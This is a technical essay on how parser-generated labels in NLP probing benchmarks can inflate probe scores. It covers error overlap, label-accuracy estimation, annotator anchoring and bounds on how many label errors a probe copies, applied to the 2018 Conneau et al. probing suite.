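Parsers with similar scores can produce very different outputs. McDonald and Nivre (2007), in *Characterizing the Errors of Data-Driven Dependency Parsing Models*, compared two dependency parsers on 13 languages. MSTParser had an overall labelled accuracy of 80.83% and MaltParser 80.75%. MSTParser considers all possible links in a sentence together and was more precise on long links and those near the top of the tree. MaltParser builds the tree one decision at a time, so an early mistake can cause later ones, and it did better on short links. McDonald and Nivre also calculated that the best possible combination of links from the two outputs into one tree would be 86.9% accurate. If the parsers had made the same mistakes, that figure would have been about 81%, so roughly six of each parser's nineteen percentage points of error must have fallen on links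 that the other got right.

The parser's answers are the benchmark's labels, so a probe's score is the rate at which it agrees with the parser. Suppose the probe and the parser are each correct on 85% of the sentences in a two-class task such as Tense. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 72.25% of sentences and both wrong on 2.25%, so they agree on 74.5%. If they err on exactly the same sentences, they agree on 100%. A probe with a true accuracy of 85% can therefore score 74.5% or 100%, depending on how much its errors overlap with the parser's.

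Agreement between two accurate systems is high even when neither has copied the other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, points out that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items. A common correction is error consistency, which applies Cohen's kappa to whether each system is right or wrong on each item:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

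Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that if two systems are equally accurate, and one copies the other's response with some probability and otherwise answers independently, κ equals that probability. In the Tense example, a probe that copied half of the parser's responses would have a κ of 0.5 and agree with the parser on about 87% of sentences, but its true accuracy would still be 85%.

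The measure can't be high when the two accuracies are far apart, and it is noisy. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 items, a 95% confidence interval could span about 0.2. The measure also treats two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. They can't differ in a two-class task, but in TreeDepth a parser might output 7 and a probe 9 when the answer is 8. The measure counts this as agreement, but the benchmark gives the probe no credit.

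### How closely students copy their teachers

Researchers have measured copying directly in knowledge distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers ("students") to reproduce the outputs of others ("teachers"). For the easy task of recognising handwritten digits, they gave the teacher only 200 training images, which left it 84% to 86% accurate. They then trained an identical network on the teacher's answers to many more images, up to several hundred thousand. With enough of them, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. The teacher was wrong on at least 14% of those test images, so the student must have reproduced more than nine in ten of its mistakes.

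In a harder task with 100 kinds of object, agreement rose with more data but stayed far below 99%, although student and teacher again had the same design. With a small training set, the student was even more accurate than its teacher, so it must have failed to copy some of the teacher's mistakes. Stanton and colleagues also found imperfect copying when the task was to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between how often a student agrees with its teacher and how well it performs. The correlation was negative on two sets of arithmetic problems.

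How closely a network copies its parser could fall anywhere between the results for digits and those for objects. Parser-trained networks have millions of examples, which helps copying, but each example gives only the tree the parser chose, whereas Stanton and colleagues' students were given the teacher's probability for every possible answer. We therefore can't tell how many of the parser's errors an encoder carries just from knowing that it was trained on the parser's output.

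### What happens when two parsers must agree

Vinyals and colleagues made a second training set of about 11 million sentences for which two parsers, BerkeleyParser and ZPar, had produced the same tree. A single network with attention, trained on this set, reached an F1 of 92.5 in their 2015 preprint. The published version gives 92.1, because they had by then removed every development and test sentence from the training data. One reviewer had worried that the network might be reproducing memorised parser output for test sentences. The small drop suggests that memorisation contributed little, if anything, to the score.

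Both figures are well above the 90.4 listed for each parser trained on the Wall Street Journal alone. A student that copied all of its teachers' mistakes couldn't beat them both, so the agreement filter seems to have removed many of those mistakes. But the filter wasn't the only change, since the earlier 90.5 came from a network that had no attention and was trained on a smaller dataset.

In a cleaner comparison, Weiss, Alberti and colleagues (2015) used versions of the same two parsers to make training data for a neural dependency parser (*Structured Training for Neural Network Transition-Based Parsing*). BerkeleyParser's trees alone gave modest gains, and trees on which both parsers agreed gave significantly larger ones.

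The two parsers agreed on only 36% of the sentences in the tuning set. In those sentences, they attached 97.26% of words to the right governing word. The sentences were easier than average, averaging 15 words against 24 for the whole set, so filtering for agreement gets some of its accuracy by discarding hard sentences.

The remaining 2.74% are words for which both parsers chose the same wrong attachment (or the hand-made tree was wrong). Filtering for agreement removes errors that only one parser makes but keeps the shared ones because, as Weiss and colleagues explain, agreement is evidence of correctness only if the parsers have different biases. Their copy of ZPar improved much less when retrained on the agreed trees than on BerkeleyParser's trees alone, and they suspect that the agreed trees were too similar to what it already produced.

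### Probes that learn the errors themselves

A probe is exposed to parser errors through its training labels, even if its encoder has never seen a parser's output. If about 15% of the Tense labels in the training set are wrong, as the hand check of the test set suggests, the probe trains on roughly 15,000 wrong labels and can learn any pattern they follow.

The simplest encoder in the 2018 suite averages fastText word vectors, which weren't trained on parses. A probe on this encoder scored 89.1% on Tense, where the hand check found only 85% of the labels correct. Unless that estimate is several points too low, the probe must have matched some wrong labels, and training the encoder on parses can't be the reason.

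A probe can predict the parser's errors from fairly ordinary information in the vectors, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, the classes of the words, and perhaps the length of the sentence. The benchmark can therefore favour an encoder that preserves shallower information. For example, the parser builds the wrong tree for "The boy opened the letter with a knife". The probe can predict that tree if the encoder preserves the sequence of word classes. If the encoder instead preserves the fact that people open letters with knives, the probe can predict the correct tree, but it would then lose a point for TreeDepth on this sentence.

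Conneau and colleagues chose large training sets and multi-layer probes, which also make errors easier to learn. A larger probe could learn a rule such as "past, unless the subject is plural and the verb doesn't change its form", which a small linear probe would struggle with.

Parser labels distort a probe's score less when they appear only in the training set. For their tree comparison, Shi and colleagues froze their translation encoders and trained a new decoder on each one to write parse trees, mostly using trees from the Charniak-Johnson parser. Such a decoder is a very powerful probe and could have learned that parser's systematic errors. But they scored it on hand-made trees, so copied errors counted against it and could not have inflated its score. F1 was about 80 for the translation encoders and 59 for the encoder trained to copy its English input, in each case on the minority of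 test sentences for which the scoring program accepted the tree. These scores may understate how much syntactic information the encoders held.

### Sentences that mislead both systems

A probe on averaged word vectors could also have matched wrong Tense labels without learning anything about the parser. Conneau and colleagues attribute the high score to redundancy. In 95.2% of the Tense test sentences, the target verb's tense is the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can usually succeed without finding the main verb. For grammatical number, the figures are 75.9% for SubjNum and 78.7% for ObjNum.

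The shortcut can lead a probe to the same wrong answer as the parser. In the invented sentence "The boy who said he left early is my cousin", the main verb is "is", so the correct label is PRES. A parser that mistakes "said" or "left" for the main verb will produce the label PAST. Even if it was trained on gold labels, a probe that predicts the most common tense in the sentence will also output PAST, because two of the three verbs are in the past tense.

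The closest evidence on how often encoders and parsers fail on the same sentences comes from *Encodings of Source Syntax* (Chang and Rafferty, 2020). Chang and Rafferty trained encoders to translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, using 11 million sentences from United Nations documents. They then trained probes to predict each word's part-of-speech tag and the labels of its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent in the syntax tree. For "patiently" in "The hobbits waited patiently", these are RB, ADVP, VP and S. The labels came from the CoNLL-2012 dataset, which is based on the hand-made trees of OntoNotes, so no probe could raise its score by copying a parser's mistakes.

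Chang and Rafferty compared the translation encoders with three other systems:

- recurrent networks with the same architecture, trained directly on the labels;
- the Stanford PCFG parser, the design that labelled the 2018 suite, which they retrained on sentences cut off after each word;
- a baseline that gives each word its most frequent label and ignores the rest of the sentence.

Each system's accuracy on a sentence was the share of great-grandparent labels it got right. Across sentences, the translation encoders' accuracy correlated at 0.84 with that of the directly trained networks, 0.61 with the PCFG parser's and 0.60 with the baseline's.

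The correlation of 0.61 shows that sentences that are hard for the parser tend to be hard for the encoders. The baseline, a lookup table that treats each word separately, correlates with the encoders about as strongly, so the 0.61 isn't evidence of a special resemblance between the encoders and the parser. But the baseline doesn't account for all of the overlap. Its correlation with the parser was only 0.42, and the three correlations together imply that the encoders and the parser would still correlate at about 0.49 with the baseline held constant. Sentence length probably accounts for some of this. The 50 sentences on which the translation encoders did best averaged 9.3 words, and the 50 on which they did worst averaged 21.7.

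These correlations don't measure copied errors, because two systems can each label six of a sentence's ten words correctly and still miss entirely different words, or miss the same word and give it different wrong labels. Chang and Rafferty didn't count how often two systems gave the same wrong answer to the same item.

Some evidence suggests that the parser and the networks make different errors. On the translation encoders' 50 worst sentences, the PCFG parser was 9% more accurate than the encoders, although its overall accuracy was 7% to 9% lower than that of the translation encoders and the directly trained networks. Many of those sentences leave out words that would signal their structure, as in "He pronounced the homework finished", where "was" is missing. But the comparison favours the parser, because almost any system will look better on sentences chosen for another system's failures.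 The directly trained networks also beat the translation encoders on these sentences, by about 3%, despite doing worse overall. The parser's 6% lead over the directly trained networks is more convincing, though the choice of sentences probably helped the parser there too.

For the 2018 suite, this suggests that shared cues produce some copied errors but perhaps not very many, since a PCFG and a recurrent network work so differently. The 0.84 between two kinds of recurrent network is more worrying for newer benchmarks, because current parsers are usually neural networks and may make errors on the same sentences as the encoders whose probing data they label.

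### The three routes compared

The table gives the predictions that follow if one route is at work and the other two are not.

| Route | Source of the copied error | What it predicts | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder route | The encoder learned it from the parser's trees | Encoders trained on that parser's output copy more errors than similar encoders trained on other tasks | In the labels and in the encoder, whose vectors contain the parser's mistakes |
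| Probe route | The probe learned it from parser labels in its training set | Encoders that never saw a parse also yield copied errors; these become rarer if the probe trains on gold labels | In the labels, which teach the probe to answer wrongly; the encoder may be sound |
| Shared-cue route | The same feature of the sentence misled the parser and the probe | Copied errors remain when the probe trains on gold labels, even if the encoder never saw a parse | In the encoder or the probe, which fails on the sentence, and in the labels, which hide the failure |

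## Measuring how many labels are correct

A probe can copy more errors when more of a benchmark's labels are wrong, so anyone judging its score needs to estimate label accuracy (*a*). They can do this by checking a sample of the labels by hand.

### The procedure

1. Draw sentences at random from the finished test set.
2. Have a trained person work out the correct label for each one.
3. Divide the number of parser labels that match by the number of sentences. The result is the estimate of *a*.
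4. Attach a confidence interval, which shows how far the luck of the draw could have moved the estimate.

The sample has to come from the finished test set because balancing the classes changes the error rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sentences contain a rare construction, and the parser recognises all of them but also wrongly finds the construction in 1% of the other 9,900. The parser is right about 99% of the sentences, yet about half of the sentences it assigns to the rare class don't belong there. If a benchmark includes as many examples of this class as of the common ones, far more than 1% of its labels will be wrong.

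The sample must also be random. Some programs find errors quickly by flagging suspicious labels, but Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that a sample chosen this way can give a biased error rate.

*A Scalable Pipeline for Estimating Verb Frame Frequencies Using Large Language Models* (2025), a study of which constructions verbs occur in, is a recent example of steps 2 and 3. A linguist annotated 300 sentences by hand, 100 for each of three verbs, and the researchers compared these annotations with the output of three automatic parsers. For the verb "loan", the best parser, GPT-4o, matched the linguist on 74 of 100 sentences. With so few sentences, the 95% interval runs from 64% to 82%.

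A tool's published accuracy can't replace such a check, even when the type of text is the same, because it may cover a different task. Waldis and colleagues relied on spaCy's published figures, but acknowledge that these measure both finding the names in a text and classifying them, while their probes only had to classify names.

### The five estimates for the 2018 suite

For each of the five parser-labelled tasks, one of the suite's authors, who had linguistic training, checked the parser's annotation of 200 random test sentences. Conneau and colleagues report the percentages below, and the counts and intervals are calculated from them.

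| Task | Correct labels out of 200 | Label accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeDepth | 168 | 84.0% | 78% to 89% |
| TopConst | 168 | 84.0% | 78% to 89% |
| Tense | 170 | 85.0% | 79% to 90% |
| SubjNum | 176 | 88.0% | 83% to 92% |
| ObjNum | 173 | 86.5% | 81% to 91% |

A simple formula gives nearly the same intervals. For a sample of *n* sentences, the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*)

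For Tense, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 5 percentage points either way. Klie and colleagues advise against this formula because it works badly when the error rate is close to zero. They recommend exact intervals, like those in the table. The lower limit for Tense is the label accuracy at which a sample of 200 would contain 170 or more correct labels only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the accuracy at which it would contain 170 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

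Turning the formula round gives the sample size for a chosen margin *h*:

*n* = 1.96² × *a*(1 − *a*) / *h*²

If 85% of the labels are correct, estimating that share with a margin of error of 2 points takes about 1,225 sentences, and a margin of 1 point takes about 4,900. Each test set has only 10,000 sentences, and correcting for that finite size lowers the first number to about 1,090. That is still more than five times as many as the author checked for each task.

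The five estimates are too imprecise to rank the tasks. SubjNum is 4 points above TreeDepth, but the margin of error on that difference is almost 7 points. The average across the five tasks, 85.5%, is more precise, with a margin of about 2 points, because it uses all 1,000 judgments. Estimates for individual classes within a task are even less precise than those for whole tasks. TopConst has 20 classes, which leaves about ten checked sentences per class, and if eight of ten labels are correct, the confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%.

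Conneau and colleagues did more than most by checking their labels. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets and found that only 18% of those with human annotation reported an error rate. The median sample was 200, the same size Conneau and colleagues used, and no paper justified its sample size statistically. The survey recommends at least 500, which would give a margin of error of about 3 points if 85% of the sampled labels were correct.

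A larger sample reduces only sampling error. The survey gives the example of TACRED, a dataset of relations between people, organisations and other entities. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% of the labels were wrong. A second team used a smaller, biased sample and estimated around 50%. A third team checked every item and found 23.9%. The survey presents this as a case for larger samples, but the 95% interval around the creators' estimate runs only from about 4% to 10%. If their sample was random, sampling error can't explain the gap between 6.7% and 23.9%. The creators must have accepted many labels that the third team rejected.

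### Three figures called a human bound

Conneau and colleagues give an upper bound for each of their ten tasks in a results row headed "Hum. Eval." and call these figures human bounds. For the five parser-labelled tasks, the bound is the accuracy of the labels, not how well a person would do at, say, naming the depth of a tree.

For BShift, SOMO and CoordInv, the bound is human performance. Conneau and colleagues asked crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether each of 1,000 random test sentences per task was acceptable or had been altered. They kept only the judgments of workers who had rated ten or more control sentences with at least 90% accuracy, and took the majority answer for each sentence. The workers scored 98.0% on BShift, 81.2% on SOMO and 85.0% on CoordInv. After filtering, BShift had an average of 12 judgments per sentence, but SOMO had 2.5 and CoordInv 2.9. The SOMO and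 CoordInv scores are therefore close to what one or two careful people would get.

For SentLen and WC, Conneau and colleagues set the bound at 100%, because a patient person could count the words or find the target word.

Inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which two people give the same label, is a third quantity that researchers often treat as a human bound. Conneau and colleagues don't report it for any task.

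We need label accuracy, *a*, to know what an error-free probe would score. Such a probe matches every correct label and no wrong ones, so its score is exactly *a*. A probe can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels.

Human performance does not set such a limit. SOMO's builders replaced "cork" with "onion" in a sentence that begins "He pulled out the large round onion". Many readers would find nothing wrong with it, but the label "modified" is correct because the builders know what they changed. If a replacement leaves statistical traces that people overlook, a probe could use them to score above the human 81.2% even if every label in the test set is correct.

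Agreement between annotators does not measure how many labels are correct. If two annotators each label 90% of the items correctly in a two-class task, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on only 82% of the items. An error-free system would score 90% against either annotator's labels, eight points above their agreement, without copying any of their mistakes.

### Systems that beat annotator agreement

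Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, found six papers reporting a total of 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between their annotators. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in court testimony. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median performance 0.836. Many people in language processing believe that agreement limits what a system can score, and Boguslav and Cohen quote six papers that say so, some by leading researchers. They and a professional search service looked for a study that had established the claim and found none.

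These 20 systems are good evidence that the limit is not real, but some may have passed it by learning their annotators' habits, so they don't show that a system can pass it without doing so. The comparison is also uneven in some cases, because researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, and performance as F1, which doesn't. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the two coincide when chance agreement is practically zero. That assumption is reasonable for marking phrases in a text, but not for deciding whether a witness is lying.

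Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided both problems with a simulation. Each item had a single number *x*, drawn from a normal distribution. Two simulated annotators independently gave it the label 1 with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

and the label 0 otherwise. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled all 100 test items. A logistic regression trained on the combined labels then predicted the test labels. Over 100 runs, its average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while their F1 against each other was 0.58. On Cohen's kappa, the figures were about 0.35 and 0.16.

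The annotators departed from their common tendency at random, so the model had no errors to copy. It matched the annotators more often than they matched each other because it was consistent. If two annotators independently choose label 1 for an item with probability *p* = 0.8, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that has learned the tendency always answers 1, so it matches each annotator with probability 0.8. The model's probability is also higher for every other value of *p* except 0, 0.5 and 1, where the two probabilities are equal.

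Richie and colleagues then made the setting more realistic by giving the annotators different thresholds for label 1, making them more consistent, and letting their labels depend on a second number that the model couldn't see. A model that always gave the more probable answer beat the annotators' agreement in 26 of the 27 combinations they tried. The exception was the combination in which the hidden number mattered most and the annotators shared a threshold and were most consistent. So a model falls short of agreement when annotators reliably use information that it lacks. This was probably the usual case for older systems, and it may be why people came to see agreement as a ceiling.

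A probe's benchmark score therefore suggests a label artifact if it is above label accuracy, provided that the estimate of label accuracy is sound, but not if it is only above annotator agreement.

### When the checker sees the parser's answer

People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured this effect in people who correct a parser's output. Five students, each with at least a minor in linguistics and two months of training, annotated part-of-speech tags and dependency trees for 360 sentences from essays by learners of English.

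For each sentence, one student made a tree from scratch and another corrected it. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth that of a parser called RBG. Nobody who corrected a tree knew where it came from. Berzak and colleagues could then score both parsers against three sets of finished trees. These are the labelled attachment scores:

| Finished trees | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
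|---|---|---|
| Made by people from scratch | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.16% | 84.86% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.42% | 87.87% |

Each parser scored six or seven points higher when the reference trees had been corrected from its own output, and roughly a third of its apparent errors disappeared. Each also gained two or three points on trees corrected from the other parser's output, because the two parsers share some mistakes and the students left some of those uncorrected too. Part-of-speech tags showed the same effect, with smaller gains of a little over two points.

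Some of the lost errors may have been correct parser output. The fifth student compared the finished trees without knowing how each was made. Where the trees disagreed about which word governs another, this student preferred the one made from scratch in 64% of cases against the Turbo-based trees and 61% against the RBG-based ones. The corrected parser output therefore seemed better in more than a third of the disputes. The preference for trees made from scratch was much stronger, at 78% to 79%, for links that only one parser had proposed and a student had approved. Turbo's real accuracy on these sentences is therefore probably between 82% and 89%.

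An experiment with Czech newspaper text seems to show the opposite. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) had four annotators work both from scratch and from the output of a strong parser. The trees were equally good, with labelled attachment scores of 94.5% from scratch and 95.0% from the parser's output, but working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. They concluded that starting from a parser's output does not reduce quality.

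Equally accurate annotations can still give very different estimates of a parser's accuracy. Suppose a parser gets 90 of every 100 words right. If an annotator corrects its output but misses five of the ten errors, the parser will appear to be 95% accurate. If an annotator works from scratch and makes five unrelated mistakes, the parser will appear to be about 86% accurate, because most of those mistakes fall on words that the parser got right. Both annotations are 95% accurate, so the choice between them hardly matters for building a treebank, but it changes the estimate of label accuracy by nine points.

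Conneau and colleagues write that their author "checked the annotation", which suggests that the author could see the parser's analysis while judging the labels. If so, the five label accuracies are probably too high. We can't say by how much, since judging one label is easier than reviewing a whole tree, and a linguist checking his or her own benchmark may be more alert than a student on a long project. If the author missed a third of the wrong labels, for example, a measured accuracy of 85% would correspond to a true accuracy of 77.5%. An overestimate sets the ceiling too high, so it hides artifacts rather than suggesting ones that aren't there.

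Having more people check the same displayed labels won't remove the bias. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to tag conversation excerpts with themes, and some of the workers saw suggestions from GPT-4. Five people tagged each excerpt and the majority decided. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 when measured against tags from people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against tags from people who had seen its suggestions. The majority vote didn't protect against the bias because all five people had seen the same suggestions. A linguist checking verb tense should be much harder to sway, since themes are a matter of interpretation and the workers weren't experts.

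The checker should therefore label each sentence without seeing the parser's label. A single checker's mistakes would count as parser errors, so two people should label the sample independently and then settle their disagreements, still without seeing the parser's label. If 85% of the labels in a two-class task are correct and a single checker mislabels a random 3% of the sentences, the estimate will be about 83%.

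They should compare their labels with the parser's only after that. The comparison can reveal slips that both people made. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels texts with attributes of the speaker, shows annotators a language model's output only after their first judgment, and this has caught examples that people had overlooked. Where the parser and the two people differ, a third person can choose between the two labels without knowing which one came from the parser, as the judge did for Berzak and colleagues. This last step can only raise the estimate, because nobody re-examines the sentences on which the parser and the people agree, so a benchmark's builders should also report the estimate from before it.

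### Sentences on which trained people disagree

Some disagreements between annotators come from ambiguous sentences rather than mistakes. In "The company sent a letter to shareholders in Ohio", "in Ohio" could describe the shareholders or the place where the letter went, so two competent linguists may draw different trees. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) shows that such cases also affect the items on which annotators agree.

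Their model divides items into easy ones, on which all annotators agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator in effect picks a label at random. Every item with a disagreement is therefore hard, but some hard items look easy because the annotators happened to pick the same label. Two annotators choosing between two equally likely labels should agree on about half of the hard items, so there should be about as many chance agreements as disagreements.

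In Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's main example, two people label 1,000 items and agree on 900. Cohen's kappa is 0.8, which most researchers would consider good. The 100 disagreements imply that the annotators also agreed by chance on about 100 items, so around 11% of the agreed labels are guesses. The upper limit on that share is 13.8%, with 95% confidence. To keep the upper limit to 5%, the two annotators could disagree on no more than 33 items.

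More annotators help because people who label by coin flip are less likely to all agree. The probability that they do is 1/2 for two people, 1/4 for three and 1/16 for five. If five people label 1,000 items and all agree on only 660, kappa is about 0.64, which many would reject, but probably no more than 5% of those 660 labels are coin flips. High agreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable set of test items.

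The model deliberately leaves out annotators' mistakes on easy items and differences in difficulty among hard ones. It also overestimates how often annotators agree by luck in a task like TreeDepth, where two people may be torn between more than two depths. It is mainly useful here as a warning that the disagreements in a blind check reveal only part of the uncertainty. If two linguists label 200 sentences for Tense and can't settle six of them, perhaps another six of their agreed labels are doubtful too.

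Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend testing systems only on items that annotators agree on and reporting the estimated noise. Dropping disputed items makes sense when choosing test data, but it would distort an estimate of label accuracy for the whole test set, since a parser probably does worse than usual on sentences that linguists disagree about. It's better to keep the undecided sentences and give a range. If 165 of the 200 parser labels are correct, 29 are wrong and six are undecided, label accuracy in the sample is between 82.5% and 85.5%, before allowing for sampling error.

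## Comparing a probe's score with the share of correct labels

If a probe's score, *s*, is higher than the share of correct labels, *a*, the probe must have matched some wrong labels, and these make up at least *s* − *a* of all the labels.

### From a score to a copying rate

Suppose a test set has 1,000 sentences and 900 of its labels are correct. If a probe matches 950 labels, at least 50 of those labels must be wrong. The test set has only 100 wrong labels, so the probe reproduced at least half of them.

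The general version needs one more symbol. Let *r* be the probe's agreement on correctly labelled items, meaning the share of them on which it gives the benchmark's label. The copying rate, *m*, is the equivalent share for wrongly labelled items. Correct labels make up a share *a* of the test set and wrong labels make up 1 − *a*, so the score is

*s* = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*m*

The benchmark gives *s* and a hand check estimates *a*, but *r* and *m* are both unknown. However, *r* can't be greater than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest copying rate that fits the score:

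*m* ≥ (*s* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

This lower bound on *m* is informative only when *s* is greater than *a*. Otherwise the bound is zero or negative, and we already know that *m* can't be negative.

The probe reaches this minimum only if it makes no mistakes on correctly labelled items. For each mistake it makes there, it must copy one more error to get the same score. If the probe in the example got 20 of the 900 correctly labelled sentences wrong, it must have copied 70 of the 100 errors to reach 950.

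The true accuracy, *t*, is easiest to work out for a task with two classes. On a wrongly labelled item, the probe either gives the wrong label or gives the correct answer, so

*t* = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)

Subtracting the formula for *s* from this one removes *r* and leaves

*t* = *s* + (1 − *a*)(1 − 2*m*)

The score counts a copied error as correct and a correct answer to a wrongly labelled item as wrong. At a copying rate of one half, these two effects cancel and the score equals the true accuracy. If the score is above *a*, the probe must have copied errors, but the score isn't necessarily too high. It is certain to be too high only when the minimum copying rate is above one half, which happens when *s* is greater than (1 + *a*)/2.

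Putting the lowest and highest possible copying rates into the formula gives the limits on true accuracy when *s* is greater than *a*:

*s* − (1 − *a*) ≤ *t* ≤ 1 − (*s* − *a*)

If a probe's score exceeds the share of correct labels, the probe's true accuracy must fall short of 100% by at least the difference. In the example, true accuracy is between 85% and 95%.

With more than two classes, a probe can be wrong on a mislabeled item without matching the parser's label, so the equation for *t* gives only the highest true accuracy possible for a given *m*. The limits above still hold.

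### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls performance measured this way "apparent" and calculates how far it can be from true performance. In one example, the older test is right for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, and the two tests agree on 90% of patients, with the disagreements split evenly. The new test's true accuracy could then be anything from 80% to 100%. The formulas above give the same range when *a* and *s* are both 0.9.

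Obradović proves that limits of this kind are the tightest possible without further assumptions. They narrow if we assume a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the older test is wrong, the new one is more likely than not to make the same error. For a probe, this would mean a copying rate of at least one half. In the example, this assumption lowers the upper limit from 100% to 90%.

The assumption is plausible for rapid COVID-19 tests, which manufacturers evaluate against laboratory PCR tests. Both tests usually need a swab from the same place, and if the swab picks up no virus, both will probably miss the infection. In studies that treated PCR as perfect, the popular rapid test BinaxNOW missed 8.3% of infections in interim results and 15.4% in final results. If PCR itself detects only 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, Obradović estimates that BinaxNOW missed between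 20% and 23.9%.

A misleading sentence can cause both a parser and a probe to make an error, much as a bad swab can spoil two tests. But we can't assume that the probe tends to repeat the parser's errors, because we are trying to find out how often it does. The evidence for this copying rate has to come from the scores.

### Twenty-four encoders and their scores

Conneau and colleagues tested three encoder architectures. BiLSTM-last and BiLSTM-max are recurrent networks that process a sentence in both directions and produce one vector per word. BiLSTM-last represents the sentence with the final word's vector, while BiLSTM-max keeps the highest value in each position across all the word vectors. Gated ConvNet, which is not recurrent, passes small filters over groups of neighbouring words in eight layers, then keeps the highest values as BiLSTM-max does. All three start from the same fixed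 set of fastText word vectors.

They trained each architecture separately on seven tasks. Three were translation from English into French, German and Finnish, using about 2 million sentences from the European Parliament. AutoEncoder and Seq2Tree used English sentences from the same source. AutoEncoder was trained to reproduce the input sentence, and Seq2Tree to produce the Stanford parser's tree for it. SkipThought was trained to predict the next sentence in a novel, using 30 million sentences that excluded those in the probing tasks. The NLI (natural language inference) encoder was trained on about a million sentence pairs to decide whether one sentence implies the other, the two contradict each other, or neither. They also included an untrained version of each architecture, with random weights, for a total of 24 encoders.

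These are the scores on the five parser-labelled tasks for BiLSTM-max, which did best overall, along with the simpler baselines. All are percentages.

| Encoder or baseline | TreeDepth | TopConst | Tense | SubjNum | ObjNum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Label accuracy* | *84.0* | *84.0* | *85.0* | *88.0* | *86.5* |
| Most common class | 17.9 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Individual words (Naive Bayes) | 24.1 | 41.9 | 77.7 | 68.9 | 64.0 |
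| Averaged fastText vectors | 37.1 | 68.1 | 89.1 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Untrained | 46.2 | 71.8 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 81.9 |
| AutoEncoder | 45.5 | 74.9 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| Translation into French | 51.7 | 81.9 | 89.5 | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| Translation into German | 52.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 89.5 |
| Translation into Finnish | 50.9 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| SkipThought | 44.6 | 72.5 | 90.3 | 85.0 | 80.6 |
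| NLI | 41.6 | 70.5 | 86.7 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| Seq2Tree | 63.8 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 95.1 | 95.1 |

Seq2Tree has the highest score on all five tasks and scores above label accuracy on four of them. Conneau and colleagues inferred from this that the encoder had learned to mimic the parser's errors. This inference involves two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the probe's answers include copied errors, and the second is that those errors came from the encoder, which had learned them from the parser's trees.

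### How many errors Seq2Tree's probes copied

ObjNum has the largest excess. Based on the hand check, an estimated 8,650 of its 10,000 test sentences have correct labels and 1,350 have wrong ones. Seq2Tree's probe matched 9,510 labels. Even if it matched all 8,650 correct ones, it must also have matched 860 wrong ones, or 64% of them. Its true accuracy on ObjNum is therefore between 81.6% and 91.4%, below its score of 95.1%.

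The real copying rate was probably higher than 64%, because nearly all probes make some mistakes on correctly labelled sentences. If this probe got 97% of those sentences right, it must have copied about 83% of the wrong labels, and its true accuracy was about 86%.

Conneau and colleagues published the scores and the label accuracies. The other figures in this table follow from the formulas.

| Task | Score minus label accuracy | Minimum copying rate | Possible true accuracy | Upper end of the interval for label accuracy | Minimum copying rate at that upper end |
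|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopConst | 5.6 points | 35% | 73.6% to 94.4% | 89.1% | 5% |
| Tense | 5.9 points | 39% | 75.9% to 94.1% | 89.9% | 9% |
| SubjNum | 7.1 points | 59% | 83.1% to 92.9% | 92.5% | 35% |
| ObjNum | 8.6 points | 64% | 81.6% to 91.4% | 91.2% | 44% |

The last two columns account for sampling error, since each label accuracy comes from a sample of only 200 sentences. The upper ends come from the simple formula for the margin of error and are slightly higher than the exact ones, which makes the test a little stricter. The probe's score on this test set has no sampling error because the probe answered all 10,000 sentences.

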